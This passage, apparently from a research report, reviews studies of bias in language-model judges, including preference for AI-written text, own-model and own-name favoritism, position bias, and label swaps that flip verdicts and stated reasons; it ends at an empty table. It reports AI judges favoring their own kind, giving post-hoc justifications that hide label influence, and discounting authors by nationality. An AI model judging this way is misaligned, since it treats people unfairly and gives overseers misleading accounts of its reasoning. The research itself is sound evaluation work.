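In September 2025, PNAS published a letter about the study and a reply. In the letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the judges were not told who wrote the texts, so they might have been responding to superficial regularities of style, which should not be called "group-based bias". Yu also suggested that some of the human-written texts, especially those by amateurs, might have been less polished, and that if models learn to imitate effective communication, their preference might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

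In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They had included human judges because the model-written texts might be more effective. If "effective" doesn't mean effective with people, they argued, the finding means that models communicate better with AI agents than humans do, which is the risk they set out to study.

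Better polish probably doesn't explain the models' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. The human assistants chose those descriptions only 36% of the time, and they should have noticed if the human-written ones were visibly worse. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for papers and films, where people also leaned toward GPT-4's text.

The two sides disagree less about style than their exchange suggests. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the judges may have reacted to features typical of AI prose and so favored whatever the prose described, a "halo" effect. They still consider this a defect because the style of a listing is not evidence about the product, and they note that it harms people in the same way whatever its cause. Neither letter shows whether the judges recognized the author as an AI, and the experiment did not test this.

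Formatting may be one of the features involved. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared people's and models' choices on 30 pairs in which one version used markdown, a simple way of adding headings, bullet points and bold type. Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time, and four of the five judge models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as the annotators did. The individual figures are rough because there were so few pairs, but a gap this large could explain much of a preference for AI prose when the AI version has more formatting.

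Models may also favor model-written text because it reads more like sales copy. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools and found that all five models favored sales copy over a neutral description. In the 2024 version of their study, Laurito and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for an advertisement that would attract buyers and a plainer one that asked only for a product listing. Most judges' preference for GPT-4's descriptions barely changed, so an instruction to sell was not the main cause, though GPT-4 may write persuasively without one.

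Length is harder to rule out because the two product-writing prompts, unlike the one for abstracts, set no limit. Some of the preference on products could therefore be a preference for longer descriptions. However, the assistants read the same texts and evidently did not choose between them based on length.

The judges may also have been reacting against signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, which human writing sometimes carries and model-written text mostly lacks. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that familiar social biases, triggered by such signs, could produce the same results, and they suspect that both causes contribute. In that case, the bias would do the most harm to people who already face discrimination.

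### How a habit of picking the first item hides a preference

Several of the judges had a position bias, which pulls a score toward 50% when every pair appears in both orders. Laurito and colleagues report that Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time, and Qwen picked the first paper only 40% of the time.

What looks like a mild preference for model-written text can conceal a large effect of presentation order. When Llama chose between human-written product descriptions and its own, it chose its own 63% of the time. But according to Żatuchin's analysis, for 72% of the products Llama picked whichever description was in the same position when the order was swapped, so order alone determined those choices.

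For every 100 products, Llama made 200 choices, two per product, one in each order. On 72 products, the order determined its choice, so it chose the model-written and human-written versions 72 times each. It chose the model-written version 63% of the time overall, or 126 times, so the remaining 54 of those choices came from the 28 products on which it chose the same text in both orders. It therefore chose the model-written version for about 27 of those 28 products, or 96%. Choosing it for all 28 would have raised the overall share only to 64%.

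Llama chose the model-written version 63% of the time overall and 96% of the time when the text, rather than its position, made the difference. The 96% isn't necessarily the true strength of its preference, because a judge may fall back on position when two texts seem equally good. In that case, many of the 72 products were close to ties.

Llama was an extreme case, but presentation order affected other comparisons too. In the 27 comparisons with usable records, Żatuchin found that order decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Excluding those items changed the score by an average of 14.5 points. The published averages therefore probably understate how consistently the judges favored model-written text when their choice depended on the text.

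Newer models still have these biases. When models chose between identical tool listings in *Advertising to Agents*, being listed first raised a tool's share of the choices by about 72 percentage points, except with Claude, which favored the second tool. A judge usually sees a real dispute in only one order, so a preference for one position would help whichever party appeared there.

### Newer models

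The models in the PNAS study date from 2023 and 2024. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated its three experiments with current models, but some researchers have since studied similar questions.

The closest recent blind test concerns fiction. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. People and one open-weight judge model rated the unlabeled stories on 11 qualities. The judge model rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11, while people did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. On novelty, people's average ratings were 3.03 for the human stories and 3.18 for the AI ones, while the judge model's were 4.20 and 4.90.

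Those ratings are weaker evidence of AI–AI bias than they seem. The PNAS study measures the bias by how much more the judge favors AI text than people do, and by that measure it appears for nine of the 11 qualities. For creativity, the gap between ratings of AI and human stories was about a tenth of a point for both the judge and people, and for elaboration the judge's gap was smaller than people's. The judge gave every AI story the maximum of 5 for both qualities, which left no room on the scale for a larger gap. The human stories came from forum users, so Yu's point about amateur writing is more relevant here than it was for product listings. They also responded to different prompts from the AI stories.

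In *LitReview Arena*, an automated judge put GPT-5.2's literature reviews far above the human-written ones that experts ranked first, which suggests that people and models still disagree. The disagreement is not universal, though. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models that chose blind between human and AI passages in various literary styles picked the AI passage about half the time.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) studied AI shoppers, which responded to prices and ratings as well as product descriptions. When an AI seller rewrote a product's description using competitors' sales data, the product's market share among these shoppers rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average. This suggests that better wording may have only a modest effect when a judge has other information to consider. However, the study did not compare human and AI authors, and it measured market share rather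 than choices between two texts.

Studies that compare different pieces of work are harder to interpret than studies that compare two descriptions of the same thing. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers preferred AI-written research papers to human-written ones in 66% of head-to-head comparisons and the human-written ones in 26%, but the papers may have differed in quality. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. Reviews written with a language model's help at first seemed especially lenient toward papers written with such help, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality. Those reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and weak papers were more likely to have been written with a model's help.

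### What this means for a dispute

The judges in the PNAS study were asked to choose a product, but the prose of the descriptions still influenced their choices. The judge model in the hypothetical code dispute likewise has to rule on the code, so the agent's fluent writing would probably help its appeal somewhat.

It is unclear how much this preference would help AI agents in disputes. The texts in each pair described the same item, so the judges had little besides the writing to go on. In a dispute, the parties contradict each other, and the file may contain test results that settle the matter. The 53-point gap for products is therefore a poor guide to how many verdicts would change. Style is most likely to matter when the evidence is thin or balanced.

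The advantage, whatever its size, comes from how the statement is written, not from who submits it. The maintainer could gain the same advantage by asking a chatbot to write her reply, and an agent instructed to answer in curt fragments might lose it. Laurito and colleagues warn that this advantage could work as a "gate tax" on people who have to pay for a good model to get a fair hearing. The tax would apply even in a dispute without an AI agent. If two human contributors disagreed about the same change and only one had a model draft her argument, the judge could favor her for the same reason it favored the agent.

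## Whether judges favor their own model or any model

The AI agent in a dispute may run on the same model as the judge. In the large set of agent-written pull requests described earlier, the AI reviewer was usually the same product as the author. If judges favor only their own model's text, the project in the hypothetical code dispute could remove the agent's advantage by choosing a judge from another company. That wouldn't work if judges favor all model-written text, because every agent would then have an advantage over the human.

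Comparing a judge's own text with human text can't show whether the judge favors its own model or any model, because its own text is also model-written. To distinguish the two, researchers need several models that each write texts and also judge one another's.

### The own-model premium

The PNAS study used the same five models as writers and judges. Its results therefore fill a five-by-five grid for each kind of item, and each cell shows how often one judge chose one writer's text over the human version. Żatuchin rebuilt the grids for products, papers and films from the study's public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices, and fitted this model to them:

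y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

- y_ij is the share of choices in which judge j picked writer i's text over the human-written one.
- μ is the typical share across the whole grid.
- a_i is how much more or less often judges in general pick writer i's text.
- b_j is how much more or less often judge j picks model-written text in general.
- [i = j] equals 1 when the writer and the judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ applies only when a model judges its own text.
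- e_ij is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The term γ is the own-model premium, the preference that remains for a judge's own model after removing its general taste for model-written text.

For example, one cell has GPT-4 judging its own product descriptions. Judges picked the model-written version about 78% of the time across the grid, and 89% of the time when GPT-4 had written it, so a_i is about +11 points. If GPT-4, as a judge, picked model-written text two points less often than the average judge (an invented figure), the expected share without any premium would be 78 + 11 − 2 = 87%. If it picked its own text 90% of the time (also invented), only three points would be due to γ and chance, although 90% on its own looks like extreme self-preference.

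A single cell isn't enough to distinguish an own-model premium from chance, so the statistical model estimates one premium, γ, for the whole grid. Each of the five language models appears once as writer and once as judge in the own-model cells, so the writer and judge effects cancel. This makes γ the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other 20.

| Items | Judge's own model wrote the text | Another model wrote it | Premium in points | 95% interval | p |
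|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium is 1.9 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. To calculate the p-values, Żatuchin changed which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. If being the same model makes no difference, the true pairing should look like any other. In the pooled data, 17 of the 120 pairings gave a premium at least as large as the true one, so p = 0.14. The judge that picked a writer's text most often was the writer's own model in only four of the 15 combinations of writer and item type.

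The cells varied about four times as much as chance variation in individual choices would predict, mostly because of the films, so the thousands of choices provide much less evidence than the same number of independent choices would. A more obvious analysis would have suggested strong self-preference. When Żatuchin allowed only for repeated choices about the same item and otherwise treated the choices as independent, the pooled premium was almost four standard errors above zero.

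### What the test could have missed

The pooled test would have detected a premium of five points 97% of the time, and one of 3.4 points 80% of the time. It can't rule out a premium of two or three points. Even 4.6 points, the top of the interval, would be small next to the 53-point gap between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions. So these five models' preference was overwhelmingly for model-written text in general, rather than for their own. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges that this question bears on its business, but the underlying counts are public.

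Position bias could have hidden a premium if judges relied more on position when one of the texts was their own. Llama picked its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than the other judges did, but position decided most of its choices in those comparisons, compared with 26% of the other judges' choices. After Żatuchin excluded the choices that position had decided, Llama picked its own text 1.9 points more often than the others did. The same exclusion shrank Mixtral's apparent preference for its own descriptions from 12.1 points to 0.2.

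Żatuchin could make this comparison for only four of the 15 combinations of writer and item type, because the records for the others were incomplete. On average, position decided 42% of items when models judged their own text and 41% when other models judged it. Excluding those items changed the average difference between own and other judges only from −2.6 to −2.5 points. Position bias therefore badly distorted individual results, but it did not hide a general preference for a model's own text in these four combinations.

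### A larger premium when passages disagree

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, found models favoring their own text. They gave a model a question and two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one passage led to the right answer. When that was the Wikipedia passage, GPT-4 answered correctly 17.7% of the time on one set of questions, though it had answered all of them correctly when given only the Wikipedia passage. When only the passage GPT-4 had written was right, it answered correctly 91.3% of the time.

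The researchers also had four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) read one another's passages. For each pair of reader and writer, they took the share of answers that matched the model-written passage, subtracted the share that matched the Wikipedia passage, and divided by the sum of the two. This score runs from −1, when the reader always follows the Wikipedia passage, to 1, when it always follows the model-written one. On questions where Wikipedia was right, the score averaged 0.595 when models read their own passages and 0.447 when they read another model's.

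Żatuchin's formula therefore gives γ = +0.148 for this grid, with p = 0.042, the lowest p-value possible with four models. This figure isn't directly comparable to the +0.019 above, because its scale is twice as wide. It means readers followed the model-written passage about seven percentage points more often when they had written it themselves. Some of this may be a preference for a family of models rather than for a single model. The average was 0.555 when the reader and writer were different models from the same family, and 0.393 when they came from different families.

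The two grids also measure different things. In the PNAS study, the competing texts described the same item, so a judge could favor one without accepting a different claim about the world. Here the passages disagreed about a fact, and a model's own passage will often give the answer the model would have given without reading it. The model might follow the passage because of that answer, regardless of who wrote it.

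This explanation is reasonable, but one of Tan and colleagues' own checks counts against it. They asked the models each question without any passages, then kept only the questions where the model's answer matched neither passage. Before this filtering, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B averaged 0.63 with their own passages and 0.50 with each other's. Afterwards the averages were 0.63 and 0.52, so the gap shrank only slightly. The check isn't conclusive, because a model may find several answers plausible but state only one, and because each pair of models had its own set of questions.

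Tan and colleagues attribute the general preference for model-written passages to two other features. These passages were worded more like the question, and they were complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia passages to about 100 words. When the researchers cut the model-written passages the same way, Llama 2 13B's preference for them fell from 0.61 to 0.22. The agent's point-by-point appeal in the code dispute could benefit from both features even if the judge were built on a different model.

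### Résumés by the judge's own model

Employers use language models to screen applicants, and many applicants use them to write their résumés. *AI Self Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested what happens when the employer and the applicant use the same model. The researchers took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was widely used and removed the summary at the top of each. A model wrote a new summary from the rest of the résumé, within a word limit based on the human summaries. The judge saw only the two summaries, in random order, and chose which was stronger.

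Eight of the nine judges preferred their own summaries to the human ones. The study measures bias as the rate at which a judge chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the human one, and the eight scores ranged from 26% to 98%. If a judge always picks one of the two, these scores mean that it picked its own summary 63% and 99% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of quality, the bias was still 67% to 82% for the larger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It was 28% for Mistral 7B, and the smallest Llama model showed no self-preference. The three judges checked against human annotators chose their own summaries even when the annotators thought the human version was better.

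When models revised the human summary instead of writing a new one, most judges still preferred their own revision to the original, though generally less strongly.

The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates each had two versions of their résumé, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the judge. The judge filled four interview slots from the ten résumés. Depending on the occupation, the versions with the judge's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human summaries.

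These results show that the judges strongly preferred AI text to human text, but they are weaker evidence that judges favor their own model. In the comparisons with human summaries, the only AI text each judge saw was its own, so a general preference for AI text would have produced the same result.

The comparisons between models are more informative, but their results are mixed. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 39. Both judges seem to have preferred DeepSeek's writing. But DeepSeek and GPT-4o also preferred their own text to Llama 3.3 70B's, by 69 and 45 points respectively, while Llama showed almost no preference in either comparison. That could reflect a preference for their own model's writing, or Llama may have been a less discriminating judge.

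Adjusting for quality reduced DeepSeek's preference for its own summaries to 12 points against GPT-4o and 15.5 against Llama. GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human annotators to control for quality instead, none of the three judges showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

### Recognition, familiarity or quality

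Researchers have proposed three main reasons why a model might favor its own text when nobody tells it who wrote what. It may recognize the text as its own, it may favor text that is easy for it to predict, or its text may be better.

The argument that models favor their own text because they recognize it began with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose with it.

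Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove recognition causes the preference. The training taught models to pick their own summary from a pair, and they may have kept doing so when asked which summary was better. Żatuchin also cites later work by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

The second explanation relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

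perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. A model's own output usually has low perplexity because the model builds it from tokens to which it assigns high probability.

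Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They first measured self-preference by comparing the judges' choices with the human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time (1,852 of 1,960 cases). When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time (118 of 278). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

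That figure probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of these pairs, so GPT-4 was usually the stronger model. Some of the 278 votes against it were probably mistakes or matters of taste, and a fair judge would have disagreed with those too.

Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so they tested the explanation on open models. Most of these favored the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six in the main comparison did so more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the low-perplexity answer was their own or another model's. On this account, models favor their own text because it is familiar, and favor other equally familiar text just as much. This could also explain the shared preference in the PNAS study if models can easily predict one another's prose, although that study didn't measure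 perplexity.

Later evidence suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. Among the most familiar outputs, their self-preference ratio, where values above 1 indicate self-preference, was 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. It was 1.88 for coding outputs that judges identified as their own. This is some support for the recognition explanation, although judges might be more likely to claim an output as their own when they think it is good.

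A model may also favor its own text because that text is better, which would not be a bias. Żatuchin cites work by Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that most of the self-preference of strong judges was justified on tasks with checkable answers, because their answers were right. To account for differences in quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' scores with those of other models used as a reference, and found that the style of a response still influenced self-preference. On matters of judgment, such as the duplicated code in the hypothetical dispute, a judge that shares the agent's taste in code could favor the agent without making a detectable mistake.

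### Judges released since 2025

Individual models can have large biases even when the average premium is small. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points, then showed each such pair to a judge in both orders. They counted how often the judge picked its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

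Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. The average bias over all 20 models is less than two points. Żatuchin's γ is also an average, over five models, so opposite biases could cancel out there too.

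Neutral scores also need careful interpretation. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.1 points, but it almost never picked the same answer when the order of the answers was swapped. It was too inconsistent a judge for its score to show whether it was fair.

Yang and colleagues' method controls for quality, but it does not fully separate self-preference from a preference for a certain style. Suppose a judge rates long, heavily formatted answers highly whichever model wrote them, and its own model writes more of them than most. The judge would still appear to favor its own model, because the baseline averages over many other models' answers. The grid in Żatuchin's analysis avoids much of this problem because it shows whether other judges rate the same model's text just as highly. Another possible weakness of Yang and colleagues' method is that its quality scores reflect the preferences of two models.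 When human experts grouped difficult cases by quality, they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

Raw comparisons among recent models are just as mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score their own selections and those of other models. On average, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections higher than others' (5.78 versus 4.92), while Grok 4.3 scored its own lower (3.68 versus 4.35). According to Żatuchin's summary, self-preference disappeared on three of the four scoring criteria after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored.

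An own-model advantage may persist even when the judge is a different model from the same company. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models and never let a judge score its own output. Żatuchin reports that judges still favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In the PNAS data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, did not favor each other, but one pair is too few to test for the effect.

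The most recent check, from November 2026, found no favoritism. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) tested how models behave when a teammate causes problems, for example by pressing them to cut corners. Judge models gave each message from the tested model a label such as "complies" or "challenges" from a short list. The two main judges were Claude models. To check whether they were too lenient toward other Claude models, the researchers had four judges from other developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, label 184 of the same messages.

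The original verdict was more lenient than those of at least three of the four new judges on 1 of 52 messages from Claude models and 6 of 128 from OpenAI, Google and open-weight models. No judge significantly favored its own developer's models, but the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. It could reliably detect one only if the original judges were lenient on about 19% or more of the Claude messages. The task also left less room for taste than choosing a better summary does, because the judges only had to identify what a message did. A judge would have similarly little room to favor a style if it decided a code dispute by answering narrow factual questions, and more if it ruled on which side had the better case.

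### Favoring a name

A judge may also favor its own model because it sees the model's name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to put one of two AI models' names after each. On the public ChatGPT site, GPT-4o's answers favored GPT over Gemini 98.4% of the time. Claude and Gemini also favored their own names over their rivals'.

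The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through the programming interface for software developers, where it favored GPT over Gemini only 52.7% of the time, about what chance would produce. The interface lacks the instructions identifying the model that the public sites add, and without them GPT-4o sometimes even identified itself as Claude. When Lehr and colleagues added a line telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 94.3%. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%, an almost complete switch to favoring Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less, becoming roughly neutral between the two names when told that it was ChatGPT.

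The assigned identity also affected more practical judgments. GPT-4o rated job candidates who praised one AI model and dismissed another. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 out of 7 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash significantly favored the side linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered security software and medical chatbots. The differences were usually under a quarter of a point, so they would matter mainly in close cases.

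Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing an assigned character, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the results. This is suggestive but not decisive, since a model could follow that instruction poorly while still playing the character. Either way, the preference depended on the name in the instructions rather than on which model was running.

A judge doesn't need to recognize any prose to be biased in this way. If its instructions identify it as ChatGPT and the case file lists ChatGPT as the agent's model, the judge could favor the agent because of the shared name. Removing the name from either place should prevent this. But Lehr and colleagues always compared one AI product with another, so their experiments don't show whether such a judge would favor the agent over a human maintainer.

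## The same text with the author's label changed

Several research groups have tested models by giving them the same text labeled as written by a human or by an AI. In most of these tests, models rated the text lower when told that an AI wrote it, although they often prefer AI-written text in blind tests. The penalty exceeded 30 percentage points in choices between literary passages but was about 1% of the scale in some ratings of single texts.

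### One anecdote in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one short story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. For *The human-authorship halo* (2025, revised September 2026), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they had GPT-4 write a counterpart from the plainest version of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it in Cockney dialect.

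The judges, 556 people and 13 language models, saw both versions of a style in random order and chose the one that matched the style better. In the blind condition, the passages had no author labels. In the second, they were correctly labeled "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" or "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In the third, the researchers swapped the labels. Each person took part in only one condition, while the models judged every style in all three, in separate runs.

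The table shows how often the judges chose the AI-written passage, including in three follow-up experiments. The shift is the share under reversed labels minus the share under correct labels.

| Judges and labels | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
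| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
| 14 models judging passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

The 13 models had no overall preference when the passages were unlabeled, but all 13 leaned toward whichever passage was labeled as human-written. Each showed a larger effect than people did on average. The effect was largest for GPT-3.5 Turbo and smallest for Llama 4 Maverick. The other models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and none was newer than mid-2025.

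The original labels differed in prestige as well as in human or AI authorship, because the human label named Queneau, a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with two other pairs of labels. The effects went in the same direction but were clearly smaller, although Haverals and Martin described them as comparable in size. The shift was about a third smaller with the neutral labels and more than two fifths smaller with the labels that flattered the AI, so some of the original effect probably came from Queneau's prestige.

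The original labels had a larger effect than the neutral ones mainly when the labels were correct. Correct original labels cut the AI passage's share by about 20 points compared with the blind condition, while correct neutral labels cut it by only 10. When the labels were reversed, the AI passage gained 15 points with the original labels and 13 with the neutral ones. This may be because the well-known book was in the models' training data, so Queneau's name helped a passage more when it was on his own text, but the experiment did not test this.

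In the last experiment in the table, GPT-4 and the other 13 models each wrote a version of all 30 styles, and each judged all the versions against Queneau's. The shift of 25.8 points shows that the bias doesn't depend on anything peculiar to GPT-4's writing.

In this experiment, each model judged the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. In 1,899 of 5,846 such pairs of verdicts (32.5%), the model chose a different passage when the labels changed. Since the overall shift was 25.8 points, about 29% of the verdicts must have moved toward the passage labeled as human and about 3% away from it. Random inconsistency would have produced similar percentages in both directions.

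The labels mattered much less when one passage was clearly better. When the 13 models judged GPT-4's passages, one version won more than 80% of the blind choices in 12 of the 30 styles. The labels shifted the results for those 12 styles by an average of 16 points, compared with 47 points for the other 18. In the "Hesitation" style, the models never chose GPT-4's version blind, and labeling it as human raised its share to only about 10%. In "Cockney", where the blind choices were fairly even, they chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time under correct labels and 90% under reversed ones.

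### How the stated reasons changed

The models also gave a short reason for each choice, and these reasons often changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney version uses heavy phonetic spelling, which Claude 3.5 Haiku praised as a deep commitment to the accent when the labels were correct. When the same passage was labeled as AI-written, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible".

A more revealing case is the lipogram, a text that must avoid a certain letter, here "e". Anyone can check whether a passage follows this rule. Wright's translation does, but GPT-4's version contains nine e's. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 choices (29%) when its label was correct and in 23 of 36 (64%) when the label said a human had written it. People chose it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 under the correct label, but with so few people this difference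 could be due to chance.

Haverals and Martin interpret this as leniency toward humans. Some of the judges' reasons fit that interpretation, such as Mistral Medium's defense of the faulty passage as more readable. But GPT-4o Mini wrongly wrote that the passage left out the letter, which suggests that the model missed the violations instead of excusing them. Language models read tokens rather than letters, so many have been poor at spotting single letters. Some of the judges may have been unable to check the rule, so the label determined the outcome.

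To see how common such reversals were, the researchers had three language models classify the arguments in all 5,846 pairs of explanations. When a judge discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favoring the other passage in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity. For each of the six types of argument, 85% to 97% of the switches favored the passage labeled as human.

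The judges wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not reflect how they decided. They do show that a sensible-sounding explanation is poor evidence that the label played no part. Someone who read only one of the two explanations usually couldn't tell that the label had mattered.

### Human readers and the AI label

People were biased against machine authors before chatbots existed. Haverals and Martin cite a 1991 experiment in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when told that a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. Later studies found similar effects for paintings, music and news articles.

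The bias also affects judgments of reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same kind of label on every comment, or no label.

The average rating for fallacious comments was 2.40 without a label, 2.53 when the label said an AI had written them, and 3.35 when it said a human had. Fallacious comments labeled as written by a human with AI help averaged 3.37, while those labeled as written by an AI with human help averaged 2.59. The labels made little difference to the ratings of sound comments. Compared with no label, the "human" label therefore made people more forgiving of bad arguments, and the "AI" label didn't make them harsher.

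People may be using the labels as a shortcut. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw one of the two more trusted labels finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who averaged 28 minutes. In the Queneau experiment, people took about 116 seconds to choose between two passages without labels and about 90 seconds when the passages were labeled.

### Small effects in ratings of single texts

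Models are much less sensitive to the "AI" label in some other experiments. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics, from lockdowns to the sovereignty of Taiwan. All four then rated how much they agreed with each statement, from 0% to 100%.

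They rated every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the statement had no author label. In the others, the supposed author was "a person", a person from China, France or the US, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models, identified by name.

Compared with no label, attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok. Attributing it to "a person" also lowered these models' agreement, but by less. Agreement from o3-mini rose by 0.60 points with the language model label and 0.67 with the person label. The difference between the human and AI labels was well under one point in every model. This may be partly because few of the statements were borderline, as the models' average ratings were above 90% without labels.

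Nationality mattered far more. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model's written explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, the position that Taiwan is part of China.

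Germani and Spitale suggest that the label led the models to judge whether a statement fitted its supposed author's expected views. A model judging a dispute could make the same mistake by assessing whether an objection was typical of a maintainer instead of whether it was correct.

### What newer models do

Popov (2026) ran the most recent label swap in *Same Text, Different Filename*. He asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10, and changed only the filename in the prompt. The filenames included "Document", "Document_from_Sergey" (Popov's own first name), "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude". He first used four texts he had written himself, then 90 written by language models.

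Popov registered his predictions in advance. The table gives the measured differences in points, with results that match the prediction in bold.

| Texts | Prediction | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
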